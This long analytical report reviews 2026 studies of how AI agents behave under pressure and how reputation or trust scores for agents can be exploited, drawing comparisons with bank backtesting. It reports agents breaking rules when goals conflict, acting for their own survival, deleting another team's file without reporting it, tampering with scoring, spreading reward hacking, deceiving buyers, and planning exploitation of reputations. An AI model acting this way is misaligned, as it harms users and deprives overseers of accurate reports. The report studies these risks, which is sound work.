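Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, built conflicts between a user's goal and the rules into simulated travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine. For example, a traveller might have to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning when the rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours late. In some of these conflicts, no plan could satisfy both the user and the rules, so the right response was to refuse and explain why.

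At each step, a checker recorded which of the relevant rules the agent was following. These are the average percentages, with the change in the share of checks failed:

| Model | Checks passed, low pressure | Checks passed, high pressure | Rise in failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.5 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 46.8 | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8 | 32.8 | 24% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1 | 39.7 | 6% |
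| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 32.2 | 18% |

The two best models still ranked highest, but their failures rose by the largest proportion, much as late card payments did among prime borrowers in 2009.

GPT-4o also reached its goal more often under high pressure, in 69.0 per cent of episodes compared with 60.9 per cent. Jiang and Tang conclude that it was trading safety for success. Their Tokyo example fits this reading. The agent tried every train, decided that urgency justified an exception and chose to book a flight. But they also count well-explained refusals of impossible tasks as successes, so rule-breaking may not explain the whole increase.

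A second experiment gives better evidence that pressure itself caused some of the drop. Jiang and Tang hid signs of urgency and tool failure from the part of the agent that made the plan, but left the conflict between the goal and the rules in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop under high pressure then shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points. Telling GPT-4o to look for violations in its plan before acting did not help. It passed 52.9 per cent of checks under high pressure with this instruction and 54.5 per cent without it.

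*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour, using 24 models and 904 scenarios. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have worked at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism. Other scenarios test whether a model lies, manipulates people, resists correction or gives in to attacks. Pass rates ranged from 42.8 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Another Claude model did the grading, and its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84).

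Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. Petrova and Burden compare this to general intelligence in people, where someone who is good at one kind of mental test is usually good at others. This is encouraging for trust scores because it suggests that different kinds of good conduct have a shared cause. But the scenarios were meant to put models at a disadvantage for behaving well, so the result links performance under one kind of pressure with performance under another. It doesn't show whether performance in calm conditions predicts either.

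### When the agent can refer the decision to a person

Pressure does not always lead agents to break rules. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, gave models the role of an employee in hiring, customer support, advertising or finance. In each of 200 situations, a company rule conflicts with a business goal, and the model can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. In one, a large customer will cancel its contract unless the company builds a special feature, which company policy forbids. Each situation has a plain version and five versions with added pressure, such as a private instruction from an executive or the promise of a bonus.

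GPT-5 referred 31.3 per cent of decisions to a superior when there was no added pressure, and between 54 and 72 per cent when there was, depending on the kind of pressure. When breaking the rule would bring personal gain, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in 0.6 to 4.0 per cent of cases. People who did the same exercise broke the rule in 10.9 per cent of the plain cases and 20.1 per cent of those with a personal incentive.

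These models were not typical of those tested. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule in 68 to 76 per cent of cases before the researchers added any pressure. Breaking a rule in this test is not always a failure, because the rules were deliberately imperfect and an exception may sometimes be sensible. The human participants agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

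The main difference from PropensityBench is probably that GAIN always gives the model an acceptable way to avoid the decision. The model makes a single choice about a written scenario, and one of its three options is to pass the problem to someone else. In PropensityBench, an agent that gives up receives another, more urgent message.

Referring a decision would not help the invoice agent while its approval system was down. Referrals could also overwhelm the people who receive them. If a firm's agent handled 1,000 decisions and behaved as GPT-5 did, it would refer 540 to 720 of them to staff on a bad day, instead of 313.

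### Higher stakes often bring more care

To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers need two versions of a task that differ in how much harm a mistake would do but have the same right answer. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) wrote such versions for cases in medicine, law, finance and national security, using professional codes to decide the right answers. They tested 12 models on 144 scenarios. On average, responses scored 93.7 per cent for appropriateness at high stakes and 83.4 per cent at low stakes.

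The average hides some extreme differences between high and low stakes. Doctors have a duty to be open with patients whether an omission would be serious or trivial. In cases that tested this duty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 per cent at high stakes and 8.8 per cent at low stakes. But on medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models scored lower at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 to 30.0 per cent.

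Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute both results to models' tendency to disclose more when a situation seems more serious. This makes models more likely to follow a rule that requires disclosure, but also more likely to break one that forbids it. Higher stakes can therefore create pressure by giving an agent a stronger reason to break a rule. A $400,000 invoice might make an agent check the bank details twice, or make it less willing to miss the midnight deadline.

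The overall gap seems fairly robust. It was between 9 and 12 points whichever of three language models graded the responses, although all three were also among the 12 models under test. The content of the test is less certain, because no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios. The models also only recommended actions rather than carrying them out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, found an effect in the same direction: agents choosing tools in a simulation caused harm less often when the stakes were higher. In each of the 16 scenarios, safety rules conflict with either loyalty to a user or the agent's own survival. The agent has six tools, three of them harmful, and a second language model simulates the results of its actions. Agents ended up taking the harmful course in 70.3 per cent of runs when lives or major losses were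 at stake, compared with 88.2 per cent when the worst outcome was a minor fine.

The researchers set the stakes high in their main experiment because they expected this to provoke as much misconduct as possible. The result contradicted that expectation, which makes it more convincing. However, the 70.3 per cent is below the average of about 74 per cent for the study's ten models, so the stakes comparison seems to cover only some of them. Wang and colleagues also attribute the result to the low penalty for breaking the rules, which is separate from the size of the task. An agent may face a small penalty for mishandling a very large payment.

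The stakes affected outcomes less than how firmly the simulated environment responded to harmful actions. When it rejected them outright, 64.1 per cent of runs ended badly, compared with 98.7 per cent when it gave only mild warnings.

An agent may be more careful when stakes are high and still cause more harm overall. Suppose its tasks grow from $500 to $50,000 and its error rate falls from 16.6 to 6.3 per cent, as the average error rate did in ContextAdapt. If each error loses the whole amount, the expected loss per task still rises from $83 to $3,150.

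### Does a calm score predict rank under pressure?

If good conduct transfers, the models that do best in calm conditions should also do best under pressure. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two such orders agree:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

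For 12 models, the published PropensityBench rates give a rank correlation of 0.64 between behaviour without pressure and behaviour under pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash lowers the correlation most, because it had the third-lowest rate without pressure and the second-highest under it. Without that model, the correlation would be 0.87.

But the correlation of 0.64 overstates how well the calm score predicts behaviour under pressure. A task that a model fails without pressure also counts towards its final rate, so the two figures are bound to be related. Looking only at tasks in which the model resisted at first avoids this overlap. Without pressure, o3 avoided the forbidden tool in 97.8 per cent of tasks. It later used the tool in 8.3 per cent of all tasks, or about 8.5 per cent of those where it had first resisted. The equivalent figure is 41 per cent for Qwen 3 8B and 77 per cent for Gemini 2.0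 Flash. This measure's correlation with the calm rate is only 0.41, which could easily be chance with 12 models. It may understate the link, because the tasks left over for a weak model are the ones it was best able to resist. The calm score's real predictive value probably lies between the two.

A bad calm score was more informative than a good one. Four models used the forbidden tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks without pressure, and all four reached at least 66 per cent under pressure. Five models had calm rates below 5 per cent, within 3 points of one another, yet their rates under pressure ranged from 10.5 to 77.8 per cent. Accepting only those five would have lowered the average rate under pressure from 47 to 34 per cent, but an operator could still have chosen Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the 77.8 per cent rate.

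The rate rose about fivefold for o3, tenfold for GPT-4o and 21-fold for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the operator could not have solved this by assuming that every model's rate rises by the same factor in bad conditions.

The models' ranking under one form of pressure was a better guide to their ranking under another than their calm ranking was. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless name raised the average rate under pressure from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent but barely changed the ranking. The correlation between the two rankings under pressure was 0.93, compared with 0.76 between the calm ranking and the ranking with harmless names.

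In Jiang and Tang's results, the models' rankings under low and high pressure have a correlation of 0.9, since only Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B swapped places. With just five models, though, unrelated rankings would agree at least that closely about one time in 24. Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, appear in all three pressure studies. GPT-4o did better in both calm conditions, and it did better under pressure in all three studies, although Petrova and Burden found a gap of less than 2 points.

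Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's main results do not list every model's score at each level of stakes, so the same calculation cannot be done from them. The reversals on medical confidentiality suggest that its result would depend heavily on the task.

Predicting behaviour under pressure is harder with real trust scores than in any of these comparisons. In PropensityBench, the safe tool fails even before the pressure starts, so the calm rates are measured when agents already have some temptation to break the rule. A record of ordinary days, like the invoice agent's, would contain even less information about how an agent acts under pressure.

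### Cheating rates for the newest models

The best recent figures for late-2026 models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

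OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

Cawley (2026) reported the results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which implies that cheating at low stakes is a warning about high stakes. The PropensityBench results partly support this, since the models that misbehaved often in calm conditions all did badly under pressure. But in the stakes experiments some models broke rules mainly when little seemed to be at stake, so cheating at low stakes may not predict cheating at high stakes. A low cheating rate is harder to interpret, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also looked safe until the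 pressure rose. The difference between cheating rates of 0.8 and 1.1 per cent is therefore no reason to expect Astra to behave better than Sol in an emergency.

No published study seems to have tested the same late-2026 models on matched tasks with and without pressure, so nobody yet knows whether Gray Swan's ranking would hold. The tracker does offer a small clue about adversaries. It also measures how often a single attempt to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons succeeds:

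| Model | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Chemical attack succeeds | Biological attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in every column, but this covers only three models, two of them from the same company.

A low measured cheating rate may also reflect cheating that testers failed to detect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor its cybersecurity tests for cheating, and found that agents sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

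Seeing a teammate cheat can change an agent's behaviour even when the stakes and the deadline stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so in 94 per cent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' answers to copy, cheating was also more common among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat (70 per cent) than among those that had seen none (32 per cent).

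In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. One agent's successful cheating can therefore affect several others at once, even those with good individual records.

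## What happens when agents or attackers exploit the score?

A good trust score brings an agent larger jobs, which let it steal more at once. An agent might be honest on every small job, then cheat on the first large one because that is when cheating becomes more profitable than honesty. Attackers can do the same damage without earning a good score, by faking a record or hijacking an agent that already has a good score. The evidence for faked records is strong, because real registries contain many suspicious reviews. The evidence that AI agents plan betrayals on their own is much weaker and comes from simulations.

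### When does cheating pay?

Suppose that whoever controls an agent cares only about money. It pays them to cheat on a job if:

extra gain from cheating > chance of getting caught × future profit lost

Suppose an agent does $10 jobs and makes $1 profit on each. After every job there is a 99 per cent chance of another, so it can expect $99 in future profit. If it kept a customer's $10 without doing the work, it would make $9 more on that job. But customers always notice, and the agent would never work again, so it would lose the $99. It therefore stays honest, and after 1,000 jobs its beta score is 0.999.

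A new customer sees the score and offers a single job worth $10,000, on which the honest profit would be $1,000. Stealing the payment brings in an extra $9,000 and still costs only $99 in future business, so the agent steals it. The extra gain from stealing is exactly $99 on a $110 job, so the score is a reliable guide only for jobs below that price.

Whether the agent steals depends on the size of the job compared with the business it expects afterwards. If it expected all its later jobs to be worth $10,000 as well, stealing would cost it $99,000 in future profit and it would stay honest. The danger is greatest when one job is much larger than any the agent expects later. The chance of getting caught also matters. If customers noticed only half of all thefts, the agent would switch to stealing once a job was worth $55.

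### Five ways to spend a reputation

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, describe five ways to exploit a reputation system, based on a 2009 paper by Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen called *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*. Each changes the cheat's calculation in a different way:

| Method | What the cheat does | Why it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Value imbalance | Earns a reputation on cheap sales, then cheats on an expensive one | The gain is larger |
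| Reputation lag | Cheats many customers before the first bad rating appears | The gain multiplies |
| Initial window | Cheats while it is too new to have a record | There is little reputation to lose |
| Re-entry | Abandons a bad record and returns under a new name | The loss is temporary |
| Exit | Cheats just before leaving for good | There is no future business to lose |

People used these methods long before AI agents did. The attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay was partly a case of value imbalance. As an example of exit, Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left the site. Some of those sellers may have planned a final round of cheating, while others may have run into trouble, delivered late and given up. Either way, an average over a seller's whole history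 would have overstated how reliable the seller was in its last few sales.

Reputation lag could be worse with software agents because they work quickly. If customers take a week to discover that they have been cheated, even a score recent enough to meet Hood's 30-second limit for purchases will not include their complaints. An agent that completes 200 jobs a day could cheat 1,400 customers in that week.

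### A simulated market of GPT-4o agents

Lei and colleagues tested whether language models would exploit these weaknesses without being told to. In their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying, and then rate the seller. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one makes $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4.

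In every round, the researchers also asked each seller some two-choice questions and kept the exchange out of the seller's memory. When asked what they would do if this were the final round, the sellers always chose to cheat. They chose the exploitative answer 63 per cent of the time for questions about re-entry, 43 per cent for the initial window, 23 per cent for value imbalance and 16 per cent for reputation lag.

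These answers are weak evidence of real plans. The re-entry question was worded as if every seller had many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not it did. The value-imbalance question was about cutting prices to gain a high reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". Cutting prices for that reason is not necessarily dishonest, and sellers in this market could not set their own prices anyway.

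The sellers' behaviour is more informative. They took a fresh identity about 11 times per run, and in rounds 8 to 10 they reasoned more openly about deception when listing counterfeits. But ratings had no effect on sales in this market, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything and did so. The experiment therefore cannot show how well ratings deter cheating when a bad rating costs a seller money. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale from the first round. Counterfeits made up about 13 per cent of sales, so GPT-4o was much more honest than the incentives alone would predict.

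In a second version of the market, sellers could choose to stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the stake if it was false. A successful challenge turned a cheating seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p exceeds 1/4. Unlike a rating, the stake also deters a seller who is about to leave the market.

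With these guarantees, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. A reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the first has a standard deviation of 21.5. In another set of runs without guarantees, sellers listed about 132 counterfeits per run, which is further from 45.8 than 14.0 is.

The researchers also tried to put sellers under economic pressure. They posted a message about higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due within a week. Counterfeit sales per run were as follows:

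| Pressure | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Pressure did not raise deception above its original level, but this is not good evidence that pressure makes agents honest. Sellers in the pressure runs could also message one another, unlike those in the original runs, so either change might explain the fall in deception. The pressure was also fictional, because the market's actual prices and costs stayed the same. In PropensityBench, where the agent's safe tool actually kept failing, GPT-4o broke the rules about ten times as often under pressure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might behave better or worse.

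Other models also deceive customers to win sales. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write competing product listings. The models invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. They did not correct themselves when told that lies would lower their rating. They lied much less when the researchers also sent them a note after each fall in their rating, suggesting that they reconsider whatever might have lost them sales. A penalty that would deter a calculating owner may therefore have little effect on a model that does not connect its lost sales with its lies.

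### Does a better reputation make cheating more tempting?

An agent with a better reputation has more to lose by stealing, but it can also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out which effect is stronger. In its model, customers entrust an agent with more money each period as its rating improves and its record grows longer. The agent can earn a fee on that money, or steal part of it and start again with a poor reputation.

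The result is simplest when reputations change very slowly. Suppose customers entrust the agent with v dollars per period, and it earns a fee of f on each dollar. Let β be the value today of a dollar earned next period, which is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. Staying honest for ever is then worth:

f × v ÷ (1 − β)

Stealing a share θ of the money brings in θ × v at once. An extra dollar of trust therefore makes cheating more tempting if:

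θ > f ÷ (1 − β)

Gatta and colleagues assume in many of their calculations that an agent can steal 70 per cent of the money it is trusted with or earn an honest fee of 6 per cent. If β is 0.9, each dollar of trust is worth 60 cents to an honest agent and 70 cents to a thief, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation. If β is 0.95, each dollar is worth $1.20 to an honest agent, so the temptation shrinks as reputation grows. A fairly small change in how often customers arrive can therefore determine whether a better reputation makes an agent more or less tempted to steal.

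The cost of a new identity matters just as much. Scaled up to dollars, one set of the paper's assumptions has a top-rated agent handling $10,000 per period. A thief pays $500 to start again and then handles only $100 per period. With β at 0.9, the choice looks like this:

| Money entrusted per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $254 |
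| $4,460 | $2,676 | $2,676 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

The agent is honest while its reputation is modest, but steals once customers trust it with more than about $4,460. It would stay honest even when trusted with $10,000 if starting again cost $1,500, and would steal at every level of trust if starting again were free.

Gatta and colleagues also find that cheating is generally less attractive when it forces an agent to start again than when the agent can keep its damaged record. Under the beta formula, one theft barely lowers the score of an agent with a long record, so a thief would hardly need a new identity. Even an agent that never steals has less reason to work hard as its rating rises, because it gains less from improving it further.

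These conclusions are theoretical and use no data on real agents. The agent in the model calculates perfectly, and its customers do not become more suspicious as its incentive to steal grows. Careful customers might refuse to entrust $10,000 to an agent with a cheap identity, which would limit the damage.

### Trusted partners face fewer checks

Cheating also becomes more attractive if people stop checking agents with good records. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how far language models stop checking such agents. In the game it used, four players must submit a four-part password to escape. Each player knows one part and can pay a coin to check another. A wrong password eliminates the player who submits it, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates a player at random. The model under test controlled three players, and the fourth followed a script.

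The table gives the number of checks per game, first for models with no memory of earlier games and then for models that remembered a partner who was always right:

| Model | No memory | Reliable partner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
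| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, which was sensible because checks cost money in the game and delay could be fatal. GPT-5.1 had the best results in every version of the game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking, rarely submitted a password and did worst.

But a partner planning a betrayal could exploit the same habit. In the earlier example, if the chance of getting caught fell by 75 per cent, the agent would start stealing at about $28 instead of $110.

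Checking did increase after a failure, but by then a real cheat would already have taken the money. When the scripted partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87. Both checked more than they did with a reliable partner, but much less than models with no memory.

The timing of failures also mattered. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the partner responsible. When the same two failures were four games apart, the figure was 24 per cent, about what an even split among the four parts would give. A cheat might therefore attract less suspicion by spacing out its thefts. Chen did not test this directly, because the partner followed a fixed script. The samples were also small, with five runs for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

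Yang and colleagues build a similar effect into their simulated market. They assume that a customer who has been misled by a top-rated seller is less likely to complain, and in their main setting this makes complaints about a seller with no reputation about 4.6 times as likely. To compensate, they propose a penalty that grows with the seller's rating:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

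Here the rating runs from 0 to 1 and c sets the overall severity. Complaint rates below 7.5 per cent carry no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Above that, the penalty for a given complaint rate is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for a seller rated zero. This rule performed best of those compared, but the simulation contained the problem that the rule was designed to correct. Nobody has yet measured how quickly real customers stop complaining about agents they trust.

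### Fake reputations on a public registry

The ERC-8004 registries, where clients publish feedback on AI agents, show what can happen when a reputation costs almost nothing to fake. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who seemed to belong to coordinated campaigns, then removed their feedback to see what remained:

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no valid feedback |
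|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

According to *AgentValve*, these figures come from tracing which accounts received their first funds from the same source. Some honest reviewers may share a source, for example if one company set up all their accounts, so a flag is not proof of fraud. But flagged reviewers were a majority on all three blockchains, and anyone choosing an agent by its average rating would rely heavily on their ratings.

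The way the registry averages ratings makes the problem worse. The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account. They also accept ratings far outside the usual range of 0 to 100. With n existing ratings, one new rating can therefore move the average to any target:

rating needed = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

An agent with ten ratings that average 50 could raise its average to 90 with a single rating of 490. A single rating can also lower a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

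An attacker would not usually need such extreme numbers, because most agents had few ratings. On each blockchain, one rating at the top of the normal scale could lift the median rated agent above 90. Such a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.3 cents on Base. Someone who can replace a lost reputation for a few cents has almost nothing to lose by cheating, even on a $10 job.

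An owner who leaves the market without cheating anyone can also create risk by selling the agent's identity. Each ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and feedback belongs to the identity, so a buyer would acquire the agent's record and could use it to cheat.

### When an attacker takes over a trusted agent

An attacker who hijacks an agent also gains the trust score it has earned. The attacker has no reason to protect that score, because the future business it would bring belongs to the agent's owner. The threat of a lower score may therefore deter a dishonest owner, but it will not deter an attacker who plans to use the agent only once.

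Attackers can turn a company's trusted tools against it, as they did in the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed North Korean hackers (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance said the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). Internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The theft shows that a tool's good past conduct is little protection once someone else can direct it, although the AI tool was only one part of a longer operation and the theft did not test any trust score.

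High-scoring agents would be attractive targets. Under Sharif's draft limits, a thief could take up to fifty times as much per payment from an agent at the top level as from one at the level below. If attackers concentrated on the agents with the best scores, those agents could become the most likely to cause a large loss, despite being ranked as the most trustworthy.

A score based on a simple count of successes would also fall slowly after the attack. Suppose someone hijacks the invoice agent, whose record is 998 successes in 1,000, and steals ten payments in a row. Even if the firm records every theft immediately, the beta score falls only from 0.997 to 0.987.

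Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor makes the score react faster. With a factor of 0.9, ten failures in a row would take an agent with a long clean record from about 0.92 to 0.37. But forgetting also helps a deliberate cheat recover. If those ten failures were thefts, 34 honest jobs, even at $10 each, would bring the score back above 0.9.

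## What can backtesting catch, and how soon?

A backtest compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. It can detect that a score is wrong when the real failure rate is several times the predicted rate, but it often misses the error when the real rate is only double. It also relies on counting failures, so it can detect a crisis only after losses have begun.

### How supervisors test banks' trading models

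Trading is the easiest place to run a backtest because a new result arrives every day. A bank's risk model produces a daily value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day counts as a breach. After 250 trading days, or about a year, the supervisor counts the breaches. A correct model has 2.5 on average.

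The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, puts a model with up to four breaches in the green zone, one with five to nine in amber, and one with ten or more in red. The bank's capital requirement for trading risk rises with the count through a multiplier, which is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five breaches and 2.00 at ten. At ten breaches, the supervisor may also ban the model.

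Two of the rules for banks would also suit AI agents. A bank has to calculate each day's result twice, once from its actual trading and once as if it had held the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count of breaches applies, so a lucky trade during the day cannot hide a bad forecast. A day with missing figures also counts as a breach, so a bank gains nothing by losing its records.

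### Why many wrong models pass

If breaches are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches in 250 days is:

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance of a breach on any one day, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* works out these chances for models that are meant to cover the bank's losses on 99 per cent of days:

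| Days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more breaches, which is enough to leave the green zone. A model that covers only 98 per cent of days has twice as many breaches as it should, yet its chance of leaving the green zone is only 56 per cent. If supervisors waited for ten breaches before rejecting a model, they would almost never reject a correct one, but they would accept 97 per cent of models with 98 per cent coverage. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low.

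An amber result is also weaker evidence of a faulty model than it looks. Suppose nine models in ten are correct and the tenth covers 98 per cent of days. Nearly two-thirds of the models outside the green zone would then be correct but have had an unlucky year.

Longer tests improve detection only slowly. If supervisors set the amber boundary the same way for a longer period, a 98 per cent model would still have about a one in three chance of a green result after two years, and about a one in ten chance after four.

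The strength of the test depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of tasks. The invoice agent's record implies a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, so the test would need 1,250 invoices to reach 2.5 expected failures, the same number as in a bank's trading year. Even then, an agent that failed twice as often would pass about 44 per cent of the time. If the agent pays 20 large invoices a month, a test of those alone would take more than five years.

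A green result also covers only the conditions of its own year. Suppose a model has breaches on 0.2 per cent of calm days and 10 per cent of crisis days. In a calm year it averages half a breach and is almost certain to stay green. Once a crisis starts, it takes an average of 50 trading days to reach the fifth breach, so the bank has ten weeks of heavy losses before the model loses its green result. Real breaches tend to come in bursts, which might make the warning come sooner but would also make the probabilities in the table less reliable.

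### The long wait for loan outcomes

Lenders have to wait much longer than traders, often for two years, so they also use checks that give an answer sooner.

A modeller can run an out-of-time test before the score goes into use, by fitting the score to older loans and testing it on later ones whose outcomes are already known. The result depends heavily on which later period the modeller picks. Kiefer and Mayock's regression fitted to 2012 purchase loans did well on loans from the similar years that followed, but a lender would learn more by also testing it on loans from 2007.

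Another check asks whether the people or tasks being scored still resemble those in the original data. A common measure is the population stability index. The modeller divides cases into groups and adds up the following for each group:

(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose invoices under $500 fall from 70 to 50 per cent of an agent's work, those from $500 to $5,000 rise from 25 to 30 per cent, and larger ones rise from 5 to 20 per cent. The index is 0.28, mostly because of the large invoices. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The operator can calculate the index on the day the work changes, without waiting to see whether any large invoices go wrong.

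The check cannot detect a change in risk among cases that look the same. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, the average FICO score of people taking out purchase loans was 704.8 in 2006 and 704.7 in 2007. A lender who watched only the scores would have seen a stable population, although the default rate rose from 8.6 to 11.8 per cent.

Lenders can also compare an early sign of trouble, such as the share of borrowers who fall 60 days behind within six months, with the figure for earlier loans at the same age. This takes six months instead of two years, but some borrowers who fall behind early recover, and some who pay on time at first default later.

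How long it takes to discover an AI agent's failure would depend on the task. An operator might discover a rejected payment within minutes, a payment to the wrong supplier at the end of the month, and a security flaw in the agent's code perhaps a year later. If the operator ends the test after a month, the flawed code is counted as a success.

### Training on good years and bad

Lenders could also try to make a model more stable before any backtest by fitting it to a mixture of good and bad years. Kiefer and Mayock tried this. For each year from 2004 to 2016, they fitted models to loans from the other 12 years and predicted defaults on that year's loans. No lender could have done this at the time, since the forecast for 2005 loans used loans made as late as 2016.

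Mixed data did make the logistic regressions more stable. Their errors nearly always fell between the worst overprediction and the worst underprediction of the models fitted to single years. The exceptions were refinance loans from 2014 and 2015, for which the regressions with perfect foresight overpredicted defaults by 303 and 563 per cent.

This success is fairly modest, because a model fitted to many years is roughly an average of the single-year models, so its errors should avoid the extremes. Using many years protects a lender from fitting a model to the worst possible year, but it doesn't predict what kind of year is coming. In Kiefer and Mayock's figures, purchase loans from all years except 2007 had an average default rate of about 3.8 per cent. A lender who expected that average in 2007 would have predicted a third of the defaults that occurred. The same method for 2015 gives 4.6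 per cent, more than three times the actual rate.

Random forests gained much less from training on mixed years. The mixed-year forest overpredicted defaults among 2007 purchase loans by 216 per cent, whereas the errors of the single-year forests ranged from −96 to +55 per cent. Mixed data did prevent the most extreme underpredictions. The forests' fixed voting cut-off may again explain some of the error.

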